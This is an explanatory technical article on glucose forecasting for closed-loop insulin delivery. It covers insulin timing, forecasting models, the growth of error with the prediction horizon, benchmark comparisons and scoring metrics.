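# Glucose forecasting in closed-loop insulin delivery: how error grows with the horizon and what safety requires

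## What a closed-loop insulin system does and why it must look ahead

A closed-loop insulin system measures a person's glucose every few minutes and automatically adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. It is also called automated insulin delivery (AID) or, more loosely, an artificial pancreas. It has three parts: a body-worn sensor called a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a wearable insulin pump, and a control algorithm that runs on the pump or on a phone. Most research on these systems concerns type 1 diabetes, though a growing number of people with type 2 diabetes who need insulin use them too.

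Insulin infused under the skin takes more than an hour to reach its full effect, so the algorithm has to base each dose on some kind of forecast of glucose levels over the next few hours.

### Too much insulin and too little

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. Insulin moves glucose from the blood into muscle and fat and limits how much the liver releases, so a person who makes none has to take it for life. The amount needed changes with food, exercise and illness, and taking too much or too little does harm.

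Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low glucose. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) divides it into three levels. Level 1 starts below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L), roughly where a healthy body begins to react to falling glucose with shaking, sweating and a racing heart. Level 2 starts below 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L), where the brain begins to run short of fuel. Level 3 has no glucose threshold and covers any episode so severe that the person needs someone else's help to recover. It can progress to seizure, coma or death. Some people lose the early symptoms after years of diabetes or repeated lows, and for them confusion may be the first sign. *Postprandial glucose management of people with insulin-treated diabetes* (McGill, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of 36 to 41 severe episodes per 100 patient-years in type 1 diabetes.

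Too little insulin causes hyperglycaemia, which is glucose above 180 mg/dL (10.0 mmol/L), with a second level above 250 mg/dL (13.9 mmol/L). Most of its harm builds up over years, as high glucose damages the nerves and the small blood vessels of the eyes and kidneys. A severe shortage of insulin is dangerous sooner, because the body turns to burning fat and acids build up in the blood. This is diabetic ketoacidosis, which is life-threatening and, according to the American Diabetes Association, develops over hours to days.

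Too much insulin usually causes harm sooner than too little. Rapid-acting insulin has most of its effect within about five hours, so a large overdose at bedtime can leave a person unconscious before morning. An underdose usually leaves time for another reading and another dose. Pump users have less time than people who inject, because a pump holds only rapid-acting insulin and there is no long-acting reserve under the skin. A kinked tube, a blocked cannula or an empty reservoir can cause ketoacidosis within hours, according to the case report *Infusion-Site MSSA as the Source of Confirmed Toxic Shock Syndrome*. A glucose sensor doesn't catch every case, since about one in ten people with ketoacidosis arrive at hospital with glucose under 200 mg/dL.

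Clinical targets reflect the imbalance. For most adults, the American Diabetes Association recommends keeping glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for more than 70% of the day. Glucose may be above that range for up to a quarter of the day (six hours), but it should be below the range for less than 4% of the day (under an hour) and below 54 mg/dL for less than 1% (about 15 minutes).

### One five-minute cycle

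A closed-loop system repeats the same cycle every five minutes. A fine electrode under the skin sits in the interstitial fluid, which surrounds the cells, and produces a signal that depends on the glucose there. The sensor converts this signal into an estimate of blood glucose and sends it by radio to the algorithm. The algorithm calculates a dose from the new reading, earlier readings, its record of insulin delivered, any meal the user has entered, and the user's individual settings. The pump then delivers the dose, often a small fraction of a unit, through a cannula into the tissue under the skin.

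The first system to win approval, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G in September 2016, already adjusted insulin delivery every five minutes using current and predicted sensor glucose and a preset target, according to *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*. Systems now on the market adjust it every five to ten minutes, according to Royston, Hovorka and Boughton (2025) in *Closed-loop therapy*.

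Insulin reaches the user in two forms. Basal insulin is the continuous background supply, which holds glucose steady overnight and between meals. Bolus insulin comes in separate doses, for a meal or to bring down high glucose. A pump's bolus calculator works from a few personal numbers, which *Use of fast-acting insulin aspart in insulin pump therapy in clinical practice* lists: a carbohydrate ratio (how many grams one unit covers), a sensitivity or correction factor (how far one unit should lower glucose) and the duration of insulin action. In its simplest form the sum is

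dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin on board.

The last term, insulin on board, is the estimated amount of delivered insulin that has yet to act. No sensor measures it, so the device calculates it from recent doses. It multiplies each dose by the fraction still to act, taken from an assumed curve of insulin action, and adds up the results. The estimate therefore depends on the accuracy of that curve.

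In a hybrid closed loop, the algorithm controls background insulin and, in many systems, correction doses, but the user still announces meals and usually doses for them. All six commercial systems that Royston and colleagues review are hybrids, though one, the iLet, needs only a rough meal size. A fully closed loop works without announcements of meals or exercise. This would suit many people, especially adolescents, up to half of whom skip or delay their meal doses. In one study, 16 adolescents used an open-source system without meal doses, and their glucose was in range 81% of the time on average. But McGill and colleagues judge that fully automated approaches have not consistently matched a carbohydrate-counted dose after meals, with glucose too high early on and sometimes too low later. A fully closed loop can respond to a meal only after sensor glucose has begun to rise, so its insulin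 comes late.

It is hard to say how many people use closed loops. In a 2025 review, Royston and colleagues reported that 58% of people with type 1 diabetes in the United States used an insulin pump. Closed-loop use there must be lower, because not every pump is part of a closed loop. In the United Kingdom, fewer than 20% used a pump and fewer still a closed loop. The same review cites real-world data on more than 100,000 users of the Medtronic 780G system and about 70,000 users of the Omnipod 5. Tandem Diabetes Care, a third manufacturer, counted nearly 500,000 people with pumps under warranty at the end of 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many had the closed loop switched on. Guidelines now recommend automated delivery over other ways of giving insulin. Cost still keeps it from many people with type 1 diabetes, even in richer countries, according to *Challenges in and opportunities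 for individualising diabetes technology*, a joint statement by the European and American diabetes associations.

### The delays

**Sensor.** Glucose has to diffuse from the blood into the interstitial fluid before the electrode can register it. In most studies the fluid lagged the blood by 4 to 10 minutes, whether glucose was rising or falling, according to *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*. The device then adds a delay of its own, as glucose crosses the sensor's membranes and software smooths the signal. *Expanding the horizon of continuous glucose monitoring* gives 8 to 10 minutes as the usual estimate and mentions reports of up to 45, which is far out of line with the other figures. Ten minutes is enough to matter. If blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a sensor ten minutes behind shows 85 when the blood is already at 65, and no low-glucose alarm based on the current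 reading will sound. (Faults that make a sensor plainly wrong are a separate problem.)

Rapid-acting insulin can take up to 30 minutes to have a measurable effect and often stays in the system for up to five hours, according to McGill and colleagues. Thabit and Hovorka (2016), in *Coming of age*, put the peak concentration in the blood at half an hour to two hours after the dose and the duration of action at three to five hours. The timing of the peak glucose-lowering effect matters more for dosing than the timing of the peak concentration. Ruan, Thabit and colleagues (2017), in *Faster insulin action is associated with improved glycaemic outcomes*, estimated that this effect peaked an average of 79 minutes after delivery, with a standard deviation of 12 minutes between people. They fitted a model of insulin absorption and action to sensor, pump and meal records from 32 adults who had used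 a closed loop at home for 12 weeks. Earlier laboratory studies, which used larger doses and held glucose steady with a drip, found a peak at 90 to 100 minutes.

People whose insulin peaked later tended to have higher average glucose on the closed loop (a correlation of 0.62) and spend less time in range. Slow insulin is the obvious explanation for the worse control, but the analysis was retrospective and cannot establish the cause. Newer formulations speed up the onset of insulin action more than its peak. In *Fast-acting insulin aspart in people with type 2 diabetes*, the faster version began to act about nine minutes sooner than standard aspart, but the time of peak effect did not differ significantly.

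Carbohydrate acts faster than insulin. The standard treatment for low blood glucose is 15 g of carbohydrate, preferably pure glucose, followed by another check after 15 minutes. A whole meal takes longer to act, and in most people with diabetes glucose peaks one to two hours after they start eating. Fat delays the rise by slowing stomach emptying. Because a meal can start to raise glucose before insulin begins to lower it, users may need to take insulin 15 to 20 minutes before eating.

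### One dose on the clock

Suppose at noon the sensor reads 200 mg/dL, the target is 100 and the correction factor is 50 mg/dL per unit, so the pump gives 2 units. The right-hand column below assumes a simple insulin-action curve that peaks at 79 minutes, with activity proportional to t × e^(−t/79). The share of the dose still to act after t minutes is (1 + t/79) × e^(−t/79). Real curves have the same general shape but differ from person to person, and pumps usually treat a dose as spent after a fixed number of hours.

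| Time | What is happening | Share of the dose still to act |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The pump delivers 2 units. The sensor reading reflects blood glucose at about 11:50 to 11:56. | 100% |
| 12:05 | The next reading arrives. The insulin has had no visible effect. | nearly 100% |
| 12:30 | A measurable effect should have begun. A 30-minute forecast made at noon ends here. | 94% |
| 13:00 | A 60-minute forecast made at noon ends here. | 82% |
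| 13:19 | The insulin lowers glucose at its fastest. A meal eaten at noon is near its own peak. | 74% |
| 15:00 | The effect is fading. | 34% |
| 17:00 | Little remains. | 11% |

At 12:05 glucose is still about 200 mg/dL. A controller that relied only on that reading would give 2 more units. By 12:25 it would have given six doses totaling 12 units, enough in theory to lower glucose by 600 mg/dL from a starting point of 200. Subtracting insulin on board from each dose prevents this. At 12:05 the calculation still calls for 2 units, but the 2 units given at noon have yet to act, so the controller gives nothing.

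The same arithmetic limits how well a pump can correct a mistake. Suppose the noon dose proves too large by 13:00 and the system suspends delivery. About 1.6 of the 2 units have yet to act, enough to lower glucose by another 80 mg/dL, and the pump cannot remove them. If the background rate is 1 unit an hour, half an hour of suspension withholds half a unit, which would have had its greatest effect some time after 14:19. Suspension is therefore far better at preventing a low later in the afternoon than one in the next twenty minutes. An imminent low needs to be treated with carbohydrate, or with glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, if the person cannot swallow. The American Diabetes Association advises people on automated systems to take 5 to 10 g of carbohydrate instead of the usual 15, with exceptions for exercise and for a meal dose that was much too large. Presumably the smaller amount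 is enough because the pump has usually reduced insulin delivery already. The association also warns that insulin that is still acting can cause another low after glucose recovers.

### How far ahead to forecast

The prediction horizon is the time between when a forecast is made and the moment it describes. A forecast made at noon for 12:30 has a horizon of 30 minutes. Khadem, Nemat and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*, sort horizons into short (15 to 60 minutes), medium (90 to 240 minutes) and long (six hours to a week).

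Most published work forecasts glucose 30 and 60 minutes ahead, partly because of two research contests. Entrants in the Blood Glucose Level Prediction Challenges of 2018 and 2020 made forecasts at those two horizons from a shared dataset, OhioT1DM. By the second contest, it held about eight weeks of records from each of 12 people. Later researchers kept the same horizons so they could compare results. There is also a practical reason for the choice, which Khadem and colleagues describe as a trade-off between accuracy and usefulness. Forecasts at these horizons have been accurate enough to be of some clinical use. Half an hour's warning of low glucose can be plenty, since sugar takes about 15 minutes to work.

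Dosing calls for a longer forecast. On the curve above, only 6% of a dose has acted after 30 minutes and 18% after 60. Even the longer of these two standard horizons ends about 20 minutes before the average peak. Khadem and colleagues therefore consider the medium range, 90 to 240 minutes, especially relevant to automated delivery. Some commercial systems, including the Omnipod 5, still forecast only an hour ahead, so they have to account for the rest of the dose in other ways, such as by tracking insulin on board. A longer horizon would cover more of the insulin's effect, but also more unreported snacks, walks and stress.

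## How glucose is forecast and why error grows with the horizon

A glucose forecaster takes recent sensor readings, often with a record of insulin and food, and returns one or more future glucose values. Researchers have tried methods ranging from a one-line formula to neural networks with millions of parameters. Among models trained on data, error usually depends less on the model's design than on the horizon.

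### Model families

The persistence forecast uses the latest reading as the prediction for every horizon. It needs no training, which makes it the natural baseline for other methods. Linear extrapolation measures the slope over the last 15 minutes or so and extends the line. If glucose has risen by 15 mg/dL in 15 minutes, it predicts a further rise of 30 mg/dL over the next half hour.

Autoregression predicts the next reading as a weighted sum of recent ones, with weights fitted to past records. The weights can capture how most rises slow down, which a straight line cannot. Some versions add insulin and carbohydrate to the sum. In *From Prediction to Practice*, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) fitted one to simulated patients, using the last two glucose values and four hours of insulin delivery, 98 inputs in all.

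A physiological model forecasts glucose using equations that describe processes in the body. The Hovorka model, for example, has one part that follows carbohydrate from the gut into the blood, one that follows insulin from under the skin into the blood, and one that describes how insulin and glucose interact there. It takes insulin delivery and carbohydrate eaten as inputs and produces a continuous glucose curve. Fifteen parameters, such as the rate at which the body clears insulin, adapt the model to a person. In *Sensitivity-driven Personalization of a Glucoregulatory Model for Digital Twin Therapeutics*, Escorihuela-Altaba, Naik and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to seven days of records from each of 192 adults on closed loops and tested it on the next three days. The median error at 60 minutes was 71 mg/dL with standard parameter values and 31 mg/dL when eight influential parameters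 were fitted to each person. Much of the model's error in this test therefore came from using the same parameter values for everyone, although Khadem and colleagues describe physiological models in general as not particularly precise.

Neural networks learn the relation between past and future glucose from data, without equations that describe the body. A recurrent network processes the record one time step at a time, updating an internal memory at each step. The best-known type is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). In *MetaboNet-Bench*, Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM that takes in 15 hours of glucose, insulin and carbohydrate data and returns 12 glucose forecasts, one for every five minutes of the next hour.

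A transformer takes in the whole record at once and learns how much weight to put on each part of it. Karagoz, Breton and El Fathi (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Transformer-Based Models for Multi-Horizon Blood Glucose Prediction*, compared five transformers that differ mainly in whether they treat each time step, each short stretch of readings or each whole series as a unit. They also varied the history from four hours to a week, and the extra history helped most at long horizons. For a forecast four hours ahead, the error of one transformer, PatchTST, fell from 52.9 mg/dL with four hours of history to 46.5 mg/dL with a week. At 30 and 60 minutes, they found no statistically significant difference among the transformers.

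Newer designs have not always been more accurate. *GLYFE* (2020) benchmarked nine models and found that the most accurate at short horizons was support vector regression, a machine-learning method from the 1990s.

A pretrained model learns general patterns from a very large collection of records before anyone applies it to a particular group of people. CGM-LSM, a transformer, learned from about 16 million glucose records. Other pretrained models, such as Chronos-2 and TimesFM, learned from many kinds of time series and can forecast glucose without further training. *Evaluating Time-Series Foundation Models and Multimodal Dietary Context for CGM Forecasting* (2026) tests each of four general-purpose models both as supplied and after further training on glucose data. The glucose-specific models are harder to compare fairly because some developers have not released theirs. *GlucoFM* (2026) had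 to rebuild and retrain three of them for its comparison.

In a more recent approach, a large language model writes a new program for each forecast. GlucoAgent (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026), built on Claude Opus 5, receives one person's glucose, heart rate, activity, meals and health profile, then writes and runs code until it submits an answer. Its error at 60 minutes was 22.1 mg/dL, compared with 23.7 for Chronos-2 with similar data and 29.2 for persistence. The test covered only nine people: three with normal glucose, three with prediabetes and three with diabetes. Their glucose was steadier than is usual in type 1 diabetes, so these errors cannot be compared with the type 1 results below.

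### Stepwise and direct forecasts

A model that predicts only the next reading can forecast an hour ahead by using a stepwise, or recursive, method. It predicts the reading at five minutes, adds that prediction to the record as if the sensor had measured it, and repeats the process until it has made 12 predictions.

The stepwise method loses no accuracy if the model describes glucose correctly, but real models are always slightly wrong, and their errors build up. Suppose a model overestimates each five-minute change by 0.5 mg/dL, and 80% of each predicted change carries over into the next. After an hour, the forecast is about 21 mg/dL too high. The model's inputs also differ between training and use. It is trained on real, noisy readings, but after the first step of a forecast, some of its inputs are its own smoother predictions.

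A direct forecast has a separate output for each horizon, and training fits each output to the glucose recorded at that time. No prediction is used as an input to another, so a small bias cannot build up in the same way. Cichosz, Kronborg and colleagues (2021), in *Penalty Weighted Glucose Prediction Models Could Lead to Better Clinically Usage*, trained six versions of each method, one each for 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 minutes. Jeffries and colleagues gave their transformer, GluForecast, 12 outputs and weighted errors at 60 minutes twice as heavily in training as errors at five minutes.

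Direct forecasts cover only the horizons the developer chose, and separately trained outputs may not form a plausible glucose curve. A physiological model avoids both problems because it simulates the whole curve.

Stepwise forecasting can also cancel the advantage of a more complex model. Dylag (2023), in *Machine Learning based prediction of Glucose Levels in Type 1 Diabetes Patients*, used an LSTM stepwise to predict the next hour from the previous 11 hours. Its error was 28.6 mg/dL, not significantly better than that of classical autoregression.

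### Known and unknown meals and doses

Some published forecasts use meals and insulin doses that came after the forecast was made, which researchers can supply because they have the complete record. A device in use has only the data recorded so far and whatever the user has announced.

Escorihuela-Altaba and colleagues tested the same physiological model twice, once with the meals and insulin that actually followed and once with no further meals or boluses and a constant basal rate. The results were surprisingly close. Over the whole day, the median error at 60 minutes was 30.9 mg/dL with the actual future inputs and 30.8 mg/dL without them. In the two-hour windows around meals and boluses, it was 36.7 mg/dL with them and 37.8 mg/dL without.

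One reason is that most hours contain no new meal or bolus, so the two forecasts are usually identical. Another may be that food eaten near the end of the hour has little time to affect glucose before the forecast ends. The similarity at one hour is therefore weak evidence about longer horizons, where a meal can take full effect.

The controller sets the insulin doses but has no control over what the person eats, so a realistic test of a forecaster used for dosing includes planned insulin and leaves out unannounced meals. Including planned insulin lets the controller compare the glucose forecasts for different doses. However, the forecaster may still get the direction of insulin's effect wrong, for example by predicting that a larger dose will raise glucose.

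Future information can also get into a forecast by accident. When a sensor misses a few readings, researchers often fill the gap with a straight line between the readings on either side. A forecast made inside the gap then depends on the reading after it. Khadem and colleagues warn that filling gaps this way in test data makes errors look too small.

### Why the error grows

A simple model of glucose shows where the growth comes from. Let d(t) be the change in glucose over one five-minute step, and suppose that

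d(t+1) = φ × d(t) + ε.

Here φ is the share of one change that carries over into the next, and ε is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The shocks are independent of each other, and no forecaster can predict them.

A shock of 1 mg/dL raises glucose by 1 mg/dL in the step when it occurs. In the next step it raises glucose by a further φ, then by φ², and so on. After j steps it has moved glucose by

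1 + φ + φ² + … + φ^(j−1) = (1 − φ^j) ÷ (1 − φ).

A forecast h steps ahead misses h shocks. The earliest has had h steps to build up and the latest has had only one. Because the shocks are independent, their variances add:

error variance = σ² × the sum, from j = 1 to h, of ((1 − φ^j) ÷ (1 − φ))².

The square root of this variance is the RMSE of the best possible forecast. With φ = 0.8 and σ = 3 mg/dL, this RMSE is 3 mg/dL at five minutes, about 20 at 30 minutes and about 38 at 60.

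With those illustrative values of φ and σ, a persistence forecast would have errors of 5, 25 and 42 mg/dL at 5, 30 and 60 minutes. These are close to the 5.7, 26.3 and 41.5 mg/dL that Jeffries and colleagues measured.

The error grows so fast because each change in glucose partly carries over into the next. If the changes were independent (φ = 0), the error would grow with the square root of time and reach only 10 mg/dL at an hour. With φ = 0.8, each shock eventually moves glucose by five times its original size.

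The carry-over also explains why linear extrapolation fails at longer horizons. If glucose has just risen by 5 mg/dL in five minutes, linear extrapolation adds 60 mg/dL over the next hour. In the model the rise fades, so the best forecast adds only about 19 mg/dL.

So far nothing in the model brings glucose back once it has drifted, and the error would grow without limit. In practice people and closed loops act against both highs and lows, so glucose tends to return towards its usual level, a tendency known as mean reversion. It can enter the model as an extra pull:

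d(t+1) = φ × d(t) − κ × (glucose − average) + ε.

The table uses κ = 0.01, so each step includes a pull equal to 1% of the distance from the average.

| Horizon | Independent changes | 80% carry-over | 80% carry-over and a 1% pull to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 7 mg/dL | 20 mg/dL | 19 mg/dL |
| 60 minutes | 10 mg/dL | 38 mg/dL | 33 mg/dL |
| 120 minutes | 15 mg/dL | 63 mg/dL | 45 mg/dL |
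| 240 minutes | 21 mg/dL | 97 mg/dL | 47 mg/dL |

The pull barely changes the error at 30 minutes but halves it at four hours. The error then levels off near the standard deviation of glucose, about 47 mg/dL in this example. It cannot go much higher, because simply predicting the person's average would give a typical error of that size.

Once the present reading carries no information about future glucose, the error of persistence approaches the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of two, or about 67 mg/dL here. Always predicting the average would give a smaller error, so persistence is an easy baseline to beat at long horizons.

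A flat error curve at long horizons can be misleading, because the forecast has moved close to the average and rarely predicts a low. An error of 47 mg/dL at four hours may mean only that the model can no longer predict how that afternoon will differ from the average.

### Meals, exercise and changing insulin sensitivity

The model treats every shock as small, random and equally likely at any time. Real disturbances are larger and come in clusters.

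Suppose that in one hour out of ten, a user eats an unrecorded snack that raises glucose by 60 mg/dL by the end of the hour. A forecaster that allows for the average effect of such snacks still has an extra error with a standard deviation of 18 mg/dL. Because variances add, combining this with the 33 mg/dL in the table gives a total of about 38 mg/dL. The total is only about 5 mg/dL higher, but in the hours with a snack the forecast is more than 50 mg/dL too low on average.

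Namazi and Shakeri found that forecast error varied with what users were likely to be doing. They tested a recurrent network on records from DCLP3, a six-month trial of a commercial closed loop in adolescents and adults. The error of its 60-minute forecasts was 15.9 mg/dL between midnight and 6 a.m., when people rarely eat or exercise, and 27.7 mg/dL soon after a bolus, when many users have just eaten.

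Exercise can raise or lower glucose, depending on its type and intensity, and the effect can last well after the exercise ends. Exercise, illness, stress and the time of day also change how strongly insulin acts.

Unlike a random shock, a mistake about insulin sensitivity pushes the forecast in the same direction for hours. The 2-unit dose in the previous section's worked example should eventually lower glucose by 100 mg/dL. Suppose the person's insulin is 20% weaker than usual that day. After one hour, only 18% of the dose has acted, so the forecast is off by less than 4 mg/dL. After four hours, about 81% has acted and the forecast is off by 16 mg/dL. The error is hard to detect early, when there would still be time to change the next dose.

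### Measured errors

*MetaboNet-Bench* is the most direct comparison of models because Jeffries and colleagues tested all of them on the same records. They started with 13 public datasets covering 1,895 people with type 1 diabetes, then excluded people on injections and datasets without usable carbohydrate records. About 15% of the full collection was set aside for testing. Errors below are in mg/dL at the stated horizon.

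| Model | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GluForecast (transformer) | 19.95 | 33.17 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 20.06 | 33.41 |
| UniTS (pretrained general model) | 20.44 | 34.14 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 20.84 | 34.48 |
| Gluformer (glucose-specific transformer) | 21.97 | 36.35 |
| Ridge regression (linear) | 22.03 | 36.46 |
| Persistence | 26.28 | 41.52 |
| Linear extrapolation | 30.60 | 60.92 |

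GluForecast, the benchmark team's own model, had 24% less error than persistence at 30 minutes and 20% less at 60. Its error was about 0.1 mg/dL lower than the LSTM's at 30 minutes and 0.2 mg/dL lower at 60. GluForecast's error was 13 mg/dL higher at 60 minutes than at 30, an increase roughly four times the difference between its error and that of simple linear regression.

An error of 33 mg/dL is large for dosing. It is the difference between a comfortable 100 mg/dL and a low of 67.

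**Insulin and meal data.** Adding past insulin and carbohydrate records cut GluForecast's 30-minute error from 20.66 to 19.95 mg/dL. They cut ridge regression's error by only 0.13 mg/dL. Insulin records helped GluForecast more than carbohydrate records did, possibly because pumps log delivery every five minutes while users log food at most a few times a day. The benefit was larger after meals.

These small gains make sense because recent glucose readings already reflect much of what earlier food and insulin have done, and a dose given at the time of the forecast has barely begun to act 30 minutes later. Food and insulin records should matter more at longer horizons, but the published comparison of overall error with and without them stops at 30 minutes.

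Including a person's earlier records in the training data made almost no difference to the forecast error for that person. GluForecast's 60-minute error was 33.0 mg/dL for people whose earlier records were included and 33.2 mg/dL for people new to the model. Persistence, which involves no training, showed a similar gap, so differences between the two groups of people probably explain it. None of the models was designed to adapt to an individual, so the result does not rule out a benefit from doing so.

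Every method was markedly less accurate for people under 20. Namazi and Shakeri found the same pattern. Their best model's 60-minute forecast had an error of 22.0 mg/dL in the trial of adolescents and adults, 30.7 in children aged 6 to 13, and 29.5 in children under 6. The persistence error was also about 10 mg/dL higher in the two younger groups, so their glucose changed more within the hour, which makes it harder to forecast with any model.

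In the lowest glucose range, linear extrapolation had the smallest error of any model at horizons up to 30 minutes, although its overall error was the largest. Jeffries and colleagues take this as a sign that trained models may not generalise well to low values, which are rare in the data. Their grouping of forecasts by the glucose level that actually followed probably contributes too. Glucose that ends up low has usually been falling, so a line that continues the fall will often be close. Trained models' forecasts are higher because they account for the chance that the fall will stop. The low group also excludes every forecast where extrapolation predicted a low that did not occur.

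Studies disagree about how well linear extrapolation performs overall. In the benchmark, it was worse than persistence from 20 minutes onwards, although Jeffries and colleagues write that every other model beat persistence beyond five minutes. Cichosz and colleagues compared overall error using data from 225 people. They found that persistence was clearly worse than their other methods and that extrapolation was comparable to the advanced ones. Both teams calculated the slope from the last 15 minutes of readings, so the length of that window doesn't explain the disagreement.

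Karagoz and colleagues studied longer horizons, training their models on DCLP3 and testing them on all 12 people in OhioT1DM, the dataset from the two forecasting contests. The lowest errors were 15.8 mg/dL at 30 minutes, 24.6 at 60, 36.1 at 120 and 46.5 at 240. The error roughly tripled while the horizon grew eightfold, which is consistent with mean reversion.

At 60 minutes, their best error is almost 9 mg/dL lower than the best in *MetaboNet-Bench*. The people and sensors differ, and the definition of "error at 60 minutes" may differ too.

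### Endpoint and window-average errors

A one-hour forecast usually contains 12 predictions, one for every five minutes. An endpoint error uses only the last, at 60 minutes. A window-average error combines all 12, including the easy ones at five and ten minutes, and is therefore smaller. Papers can report either one as "60-minute RMSE", though Escorihuela-Altaba and colleagues describe the endpoint error as the more commonly reported.

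The published *MetaboNet-Bench* results can be used to calculate both the error at the endpoint and the average error over the window from the same forecasts. For GluForecast, the error is 33.2 mg/dL at 60 minutes but 22.2 mg/dL when averaged over the window. The averaged figure is a third lower, which is a larger reduction than any model in the benchmark achieved over persistence.

This probably explains a large disagreement over the persistence error in the DCLP3 trial. At 60 minutes, Karagoz and colleagues report an error of 44.4 mg/dL, while Namazi and Shakeri report 27.9 mg/dL. Persistence has no settings to tune, so two teams using the same trial should get similar results.

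| Persistence forecast | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffries and colleagues, endpoint | 26.3 | 41.5 |
| Jeffries and colleagues, averaged over the window | 18.1 | 28.5 |
| Karagoz and colleagues, DCLP3 | 27.9 | 44.4 |
| Namazi and Shakeri, DCLP3 | 17.3 | 27.9 |

The figures from Karagoz and colleagues are close to the endpoint errors, and those from Namazi and Shakeri are close to the window averages. The two teams tested on different subsets of the trial's participants, but the variation between people is too small to explain a 16 mg/dL gap. Differences in how the teams prepared the data could explain some of it.

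The written definitions do not make clear which measure was used. Namazi and Shakeri describe their figure as an average of patients' errors for 60-minute forecasts, which could mean either measure. Karagoz and colleagues give a formula that averages over the whole window, but their persistence figures do not appear to come from it.

Karagoz and colleagues may have scored their trained models over the whole forecast window but persistence only at its endpoint. That would explain why their best model had 44% less error than persistence on DCLP3 at both 30 and 60 minutes. The best reduction in *MetaboNet-Bench* was 24% at 30 minutes and 20% at 60, and in Namazi and Shakeri's tests on DCLP3 it was 29% and 21%. This explanation is an inference from the numbers, and better models could also produce the gap. Both teams have released their code, which should show how they calculated each figure.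 Until someone checks it, it is not safe to compare the 24.6 mg/dL on OhioT1DM with the 33.2 in *MetaboNet-Bench*, or to quote the 44% as an improvement.

The same caution applies to CGM-LSM. Jeffries and colleagues cite an error of about 15.9 mg/dL for its one-hour forecasts on OhioT1DM but do not say whether this is an endpoint error or a window average. It is less than half the best 60-minute endpoint error in their own benchmark, but if it is a window average, it should be compared with GluForecast's 22.2 mg/dL, which is much closer.

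Taking the square root separately for each forecast and then averaging the results can lower a window error further. This gives less weight to the worst forecasts than the usual RMSE, which averages the squared errors before taking the root. If one forecast has an error of 5 mg/dL over its window and another has an error of 35, the first method gives 20 and the usual RMSE gives 25.

Escorihuela-Altaba and colleagues calculated both a similar per-forecast window error and the endpoint error for the same model and the same people. For the 60-minute forecast, the median window error was 11.4 mg/dL and the median endpoint error was 30.8 mg/dL.

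CGM-LSM may well be a good forecaster, but its error of 15.9 mg/dL doesn't show how far off it is an hour ahead unless we know how that error was defined. Similarly, Gluformer's developers reported an error of 15.4 mg/dL for one-hour forecasts on another dataset, but in *MetaboNet-Bench* its endpoint error at 60 minutes was 36.4 mg/dL. Averaging the error over the forecast window lowers it only to 24.3 mg/dL, so the remaining difference must come from the data, the training or some other detail of the scoring.

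## How forecasts are scored and what an average error hides

Most studies rank forecasters by average error, which does not show whether the errors came during an uneventful night or just before a glucose low. Namazi and Shakeri argue that average error is not enough to judge whether a forecast is clinically useful. Researchers have proposed scores that better account for clinical risk, but these can also hide dangerous errors.

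### RMSE and relative error

To calculate the RMSE, take the difference between each forecast and the glucose value that followed, square the differences, average them and take the square root:

RMSE = √(sum of (actual − forecast)² ÷ number of forecasts).

Squaring gives large misses extra weight. One error of 40 mg/dL adds as much to the sum as sixteen errors of 10.

The mean absolute relative difference (MARD) is the average size of the error as a percentage of the actual value:

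MARD = 100% × sum of (|actual − forecast| ÷ actual) ÷ number of forecasts.

RMSE gives equal weight to errors of the same size, even when one is more dangerous. Consider two forecasts that are both 30 mg/dL too high. If the forecast was 230 and glucose turns out to be 200, glucose is high either way and the person has missed nothing urgent. If the forecast was 90 and glucose falls to 60, the forecast gave the person no reason to take sugar before the low.

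MARD counts them as 15% and 50%, which is closer to their clinical importance, but it ignores their direction. When glucose falls to 60, a forecast of 30 is also 50% off, yet it would correctly prompt the person to take sugar.

### Why low squared error can mean missed lows

Suppose a model's training data contain 100 moments similar to the present one. Half an hour later, glucose was 55 mg/dL in 30 of them and 100 mg/dL in the other 70. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is the mean, 86.5 mg/dL. Its RMSE over those moments is about 21 mg/dL, compared with 38 mg/dL for a forecast of 55. A model that minimises squared error will therefore forecast 86.5, a safe-looking value that never occurred. That forecast does not show the 30% chance of a low.

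Lows are also rare. In the data behind *Deep learning-based blood glucose prediction in pediatric type 1 diabetes patients*, glucose was below range about 2.5% of the time in children and 3.1% in adults, but above range 27% of the time in children and 22% in adults. A model can therefore predict nearly every low badly without much effect on its average error.

Averaging also makes forecasts late. The readings often show little sign that glucose is about to change direction, so the mean of the likely outcomes stays close to the current trend, and the forecast turns only after the readings do. Persistence, which repeats the latest reading, is the extreme case because its 30-minute forecast is the sensor curve shifted 30 minutes later.

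Temporal gain measures how much advance notice remains. A common method slides the forecast curve back in time until it best matches the actual curve. The size of that shift is the delay, and

temporal gain = prediction horizon − delay.

A 30-minute forecast with a delay of 18 minutes has a temporal gain of 12 minutes. Persistence has a gain of zero at every horizon.

Wolff, Schaathun and colleagues (2025), in *Blood Glucose Prediction Algorithms Require Clinically Relevant Performance Criteria Beyond Accuracy*, combined RMSE, temporal gain and a measure of event prediction into one score. The event measure is a geometric mean. *MetaboNet* (2026), which adopts the same approach, sorts actual and predicted values into three classes: low, in range and high. In its usual form, the geometric mean multiplies the share of each class that the model got right and takes the cube root, so a model that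 never predicts a low scores zero. A model that gets 95% of in-range values, 80% of highs and only 5% of lows right scores 34%, although the ordinary average of those shares is 60%.

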